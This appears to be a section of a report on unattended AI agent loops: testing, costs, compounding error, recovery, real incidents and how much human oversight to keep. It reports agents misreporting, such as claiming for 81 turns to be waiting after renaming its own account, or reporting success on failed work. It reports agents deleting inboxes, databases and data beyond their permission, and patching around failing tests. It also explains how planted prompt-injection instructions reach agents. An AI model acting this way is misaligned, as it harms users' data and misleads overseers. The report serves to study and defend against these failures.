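Most software has no single number like autoresearch's to measure success. *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (Kenny, 2026) describes early loops that gave an agent a plan and let it work until the tests passed. This was enough when the tests described the job. But when the team did not yet understand the feature to be developed, the tests missed the important failures, and extra turns only produced them faster. For example, a screen could look complete but store nothing, or an agent inside the product could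 give the right answer for the wrong reason.

Kenny's later design keeps the tests as a *floor*, which protects behaviour that already works, and looks elsewhere for what to build next. A round goes as follows:

1. Restore the system to a known state and check that it is healthy. If it is not, record no score.
2. Run the tests. If one fails, fixing it becomes the next job.
3. Send the product one realistic request that a person wrote or approved.
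4. Record the reply, what the user would see and what actually changed in the system.
5. Find the largest gap between this and the desired result, and close it.
6. Add a test for the new behaviour and send the same request again.

The fourth step would reveal that the office assistant's meeting was never moved. The request is made in a new conversation because the agent that wrote the feature has information that no user would supply.

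Each round closes one gap but may change several files. If a feature needs a new database field, a tool and a button, Kenny treats all three as one change, so edits that help only in combination are made together. The agent may edit ordinary code freely, but if a change crosses certain boundaries, the agent can only propose it. It can add tests but cannot weaken existing ones, and it cannot change the approved requests or scoring rules.

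Kenny reports no success rates, so the account is better evidence of how a loop can fail than of how well the new design works. It also shows a limit of the autoresearch approach. Karpathy could set the measure before the first experiment, but Kenny's team had to keep discovering what to measure, and a person still chose the requests.

### Cost per accepted change

Macedo's cost per accepted change, used alone, makes a lenient verifier look efficient. Suppose two loops each make 100 attempts at $2 per attempt, and 40 attempts in each loop are right. In the first loop, the agent approves its own work. The second loop adds a stricter, separate checker at $1 per attempt. Both loops accept all 40 right changes, and each wrong change they accept costs $20 to find and undo.

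| | Agent approves its own work | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attempts and checks | $200 | $300 |
| Changes accepted | 80 | 45 |
| Wrong changes accepted | 40 | 5 |
| Cost per accepted change | $2.50 | $6.67 |
| Total with later corrections | $1,000 | $400 |
| Cost per right change | $25 | $10 |

The first loop costs less than half as much per accepted change but two and a half times as much per correct change. A team can estimate how many accepted changes are wrong by having someone check a random sample of them, or by counting how many it later reverses.

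Macedo says that developers almost never measure even the simple version, and no 2026 study appears to have measured it for outer loops. The closest available figures are for other measures. Vats and Golev compared tokens per solved benchmark task, where the correct result is known. The prices Zhao and colleagues list for their runs average about $51 per run for Codex, $3 for Claude Code and $2 for OpenCode. These averages are rough because the listed amounts do not add up to the stated total, and they count a run that ended in a lookup table the same as one that ended in a working compiler.

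## What goes wrong in unattended runs, and how much human input to keep

In an unattended run, no person reads or approves steps while the agent works. A mistake stays in the run until the agent, a tool or a verifier catches it, and later steps may build on it.

### Compounding error

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and no errors are repaired, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. This formula gives the earlier figure of 37 percent for 100 steps at 99 percent each. On long runs, small changes in *p* greatly change the chance that the whole run succeeds.

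| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to working time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's data came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks agents can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them.

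Ord dropped the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits the curve

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ),

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *s* sets the time scale. A *k* of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower *k* seems to mean that the risk falls as the task goes on. The agents' values were around 0.6.

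However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a curve cannot establish that risk falls within a task, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same curve. For example, an agent might have a 1 percent chance of failing at each step on half of its tasks and a 10 percent chance on the other half. It would get through the first ten steps on 63 percent of tasks, and through the next ten on 75 percent of those that remain. The risk would seem to fall because most of the hard tasks had already failed, even though it stayed constant within each task. Real tasks do vary in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third.

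Zhao also found that a longer task can make the same step harder. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps, which were the same in the short and long versions of the task. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

Estimates of how long a task an agent can complete are most uncertain at the high reliability levels that matter most for unattended runs. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but one gives a task length for 99 percent reliability that is a twentieth of the other's.

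### Mistakes and repairs

The usual reply to the compounding calculation is that agents can fix their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,518 runs, most of which had every step labeled correct or incorrect.

| | Software repair (%) | Terminal tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0 | 5.3 |
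| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4 | 58.1 |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72 | 19 |

An agent's steps are not independent, since one mistake makes another far more likely. But in software repair, agents also often recover, and they solved 72 percent of the tasks on which they had already made a mistake. Without recovery, a 3 percent error rate per step would let only 43 percent of average-length software runs (28 steps) succeed. Agents missed the mistake in their own reasoning in 76 percent of cases, but failing tests and error messages exposed it. On terminal tasks, agents usually noticed their mistakes but had less feedback to help them confirm a repair.

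Agents also rarely recover from mistakes when they work through screens and menus, where a wrong decision may produce no warning. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT 5.5 completed 85 percent of desktop tasks from a clean start, but the strongest agents recovered from fewer than 24 percent of their failures without a hint. The compounding model is therefore more accurate for environments that don't check the agent's work than for those that do, where it is too pessimistic.

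Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1 percent of failed runs ended on a step that was correct in itself, so a person who reads only the end of the log may see nothing wrong. When six general-purpose models read the whole log, the best found the first mistake in only 26.8 percent of software runs and 32.3 percent of terminal runs. A small model that the researchers trained for this job did better. When it chose among several attempts at each terminal task, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent.

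Agents also ignore evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents use such evidence.

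In one of the paper's examples, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A limit on repeated waiting would have ended the run sooner but would not have changed the account's name back. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

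An outer loop can carry faults from one run to the next, even if each run starts with an empty context. *ChainSWE* (2026) tests agents on series of bugs in the same project. The agent starts a new conversation for each bug, but its earlier changes remain in the code, much as in a Ralph loop. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report that, in tests on 304 bugs, agents fixed 58.9 percent when they started each time from correct code and 36.5 percent when they started from their own earlier work. Nearly half of the failures on bugs later in a series, 318 of 663, were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when they started from correct code.

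Peng and colleagues suggest a way to separate this effect from ordinary compounding. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80 percent of the time when it starts from correct code, it should complete all four about 41 percent of the time. If it completes all four only 10 percent of the time in one continuous run, something about the long run makes the work harder. The cause could be faults in the code, a cluttered context or a forgotten goal, and developers can test these by resetting one at a time.

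### A deleted inbox and a deleted database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected a personal agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue sent it messages ordering it to stop, but she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

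The failure seems to have been in how the harness managed the context. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that it happened during compaction of the large inbox, and Dataconomy reports that compaction removed Yue's restriction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, explains that a summary that keeps what the task needs can omit a rule that never comes up until the agent breaks it. The test inbox was probably too small to reveal the problem.

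A permission rule that blocked deletion would have stayed in force, because the harness enforces such rules whatever the context contains. A stop control on Yue's phone would have reduced the damage, as would a tool that could only move emails to a recoverable folder.

In April, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that one request to the hosting company Railway deleted the database and all its volume-level backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

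The agent had started in a test environment but found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, yet it worked across the whole account. Railway's API carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

The agent made a bad decision, but the harness and the services around it let that decision affect everything. A token restricted to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it less serious. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used did not. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company has recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

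In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. As with PocketOS, a copy that the agent couldn't access would have limited the loss.

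We can't tell from news reports how common such accidents are. Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions in their benchmark runs, so at most 2.6 percent of the runs contained one. None of these actions was necessary for the task, and 75 percent were irreversible. In one run, the agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

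### Instructions from strangers

An agent can also do harm by following instructions from someone other than its user, which is the prompt injection that worries Willison. This can happen because the user's request and the text that tools return share one context. Models learn in training to treat the two differently, but the loop can't guarantee that they will. In the meeting example, an outside guest could write a request for the assistant in the description of a calendar event.

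Unattended loops are more exposed to planted instructions because nobody chooses what the agent reads or questions an odd action. If a new email or bug report starts the loop, anyone who can send one can send the agent text as often as they like. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent ignores a planted instruction 99 percent of the time. If a stranger makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 63 percent, by the same arithmetic as for compounding error.

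The effect can also outlast the run, because the agent may copy a planted statement into its notes and later runs may read it as the project's own knowledge. Wang and colleagues describe this path for false information in general. A retrieved statement enters memory, another agent relies on it, and an action based on it makes a change that restoring a saved state cannot undo. They count a run as sound only if injected content gains no authority over the agent's actions.

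A developer can move towards that standard by separating reading from acting. One agent, whose tools cannot change anything, reads the strangers' text and passes on only a few fixed fields, such as a date and a number of seats. Ordinary code checks these fields and books the room. A planted instruction could still produce a wrong date, but it could not make the reading agent send an email. An email assistant is hard to split this way, because it has to read what strangers write and then reply. In that case, it is more useful to have a person approve each message before it goes out.

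### How much autonomy to allow

Margaret Mitchell and co-authors argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users give up control. They define fully autonomous systems as those that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

Most loops in use today are semi-autonomous by this definition, because they have permission rules, sandboxes or limits on turns. But these constraints may be weaker than a system's owner believes. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but it found a token that gave it access to the live database. The incident supports the argument for firm constraints and suggests judging autonomy by what an agent can actually access.

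The evidence gives less support to the idea that any loss of human control adds risk. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated check stopped far more of them than people did. Replacing a tired reviewer with a good check can therefore make a system safer, though such a check is one of the constraints that Mitchell and co-authors want to keep.

Anthropic holds that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. It opposes rules requiring approval each time, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. Experienced Claude Code users approve less and interrupt more. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The figures show that less intervention is compatible with better results,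 but they don't show that it causes them, since better models and more practised users could explain both changes.

To intervene, a person has to notice the problem, have time to respond and have a control that works. Yue noticed but had no working control within reach. At PocketOS, everything happened within nine seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. In an unattended run, nobody is there to notice, so Anthropic's position fits supervised sessions best. For unattended runs, delays and undo functions can give people some time to respond, as Railway's 48-hour window does.

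In *The Coming Loop*, Armin Ronacher objects to the quality of the code that loops produce. Ronacher has had little success with loops on code that has to last, and finds that models add local defences instead of fixing the design. Suppose a test fails because a customer record has no date. The agent makes that part of the program skip such records. The next night another part fails for the same reason, and the agent adds another exception. Every test passes, but people can still save records without dates, and each round of the loop makes the program harder to understand.

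*ChainSWE* found that agents did worse on code they had already changed, which fits this account, but it measured failed repairs rather than readability. Ronacher's personal impression is also that hands-off tools were producing worse code in mid-2026 than the previous autumn. Carlini's compiler is a partial counterexample because an expert reviewer was generally impressed by its code, although new features often broke old ones towards the end.

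Ronacher considers loops very effective for translating a program into another language, testing ways to make it faster, scanning it for security flaws and doing research. In these cases people can compare the result with an original or throw it away. For example, Jarred Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that one engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in 11 days.

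Despite these doubts, Ronacher expects to end up using loops more widely. Attackers and security researchers will run them against everyone's software, and maintainers will need machines to sort through the reports. Competitors who use loops may also build faster. The security argument is strong, but it mainly supports using loops to investigate and sort problems. As Ronacher acknowledges, maintainers could still write the fixes themselves.

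People may also lose the ability to maintain such software without the same kind of model, which could become too expensive or unavailable. Ronacher (2026) recalls in *The Tower Keeps Rising* that when work was slower, changing a colleague's code meant reading it and asking questions, which had the hidden benefit of keeping the team's understanding of the system consistent (quoted in Willison, 2026).

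Osmani advocates loops but warns of three problems. When a loop runs unattended, nobody is there to catch its mistakes. Code that nobody has read creates "comprehension debt", a growing gap between what the program contains and what its owners understand. People may also slip into "cognitive surrender", accepting whatever the loop returns.

Strong evidence supports the warning about mistakes. Agents often report success on failed work, and failed runs usually end on a step that looks correct. Comprehension debt is harder to measure, but the amount of code agents write makes it plausible. Carlini's agents wrote about 100,000 lines in two weeks, or roughly 7,000 a day. At an assumed speed of 400 lines an hour, reading it all would take nearly 18 hours a day.

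The evidence on cognitive surrender is mixed. People who had answered an agent's questions checked its work less carefully, and testers let dangerous commands through more often as they saw more prompts. But Claude Code users were far more likely to reject its plans than its individual actions. A loop that presents one clear decision a day may hold people's attention better than one that asks for approval every few minutes.

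*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* proposes that people work "on the loop", improving its specifications, checks and guidance instead of inspecting each result. Carlini did this by writing a new test whenever the agents kept making the same mistake. This approach suits recurring, reversible mistakes, but it offers less protection against an agent's first irreversible mistake, because people add the new check only after the damage is done.

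### What advocates leave to people

People who build and promote loops still keep some decisions for a person.

| Decision left to a person | Who recommends or does this |
|---|---|
| Confirming that code works before it ships | Osmani |
| Handling whatever the loop could not resolve | Osmani |
| Approving high-stakes changes to running systems | Anthropic |
| Writing the specifications, with an agent's help | Huntley |
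| Approving the test requests and scoring rules | Kenny |

Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* puts a review gate between the loops' output and the live product, even when many loops run at once, and keeps people responsible for the whole system. For office work, Anthropic describes a user who always lets Claude read a calendar but requires approval before it sends anyone an invitation. With the same setting, the assistant in the meeting example would find a room by itself but wait for approval before sending the nine notices.

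Approving only irreversible actions need not take much time. If the nightly loop made its maximum of 960 model calls, each led to one tool call, and Anthropic's figure of 0.8 percent irreversible actions applied, about eight actions would need approval. The harness could queue them for a developer to review in the morning and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on them. The harness would have to identify these actions by the tool used and what that tool can reach, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether anyone can undo it.
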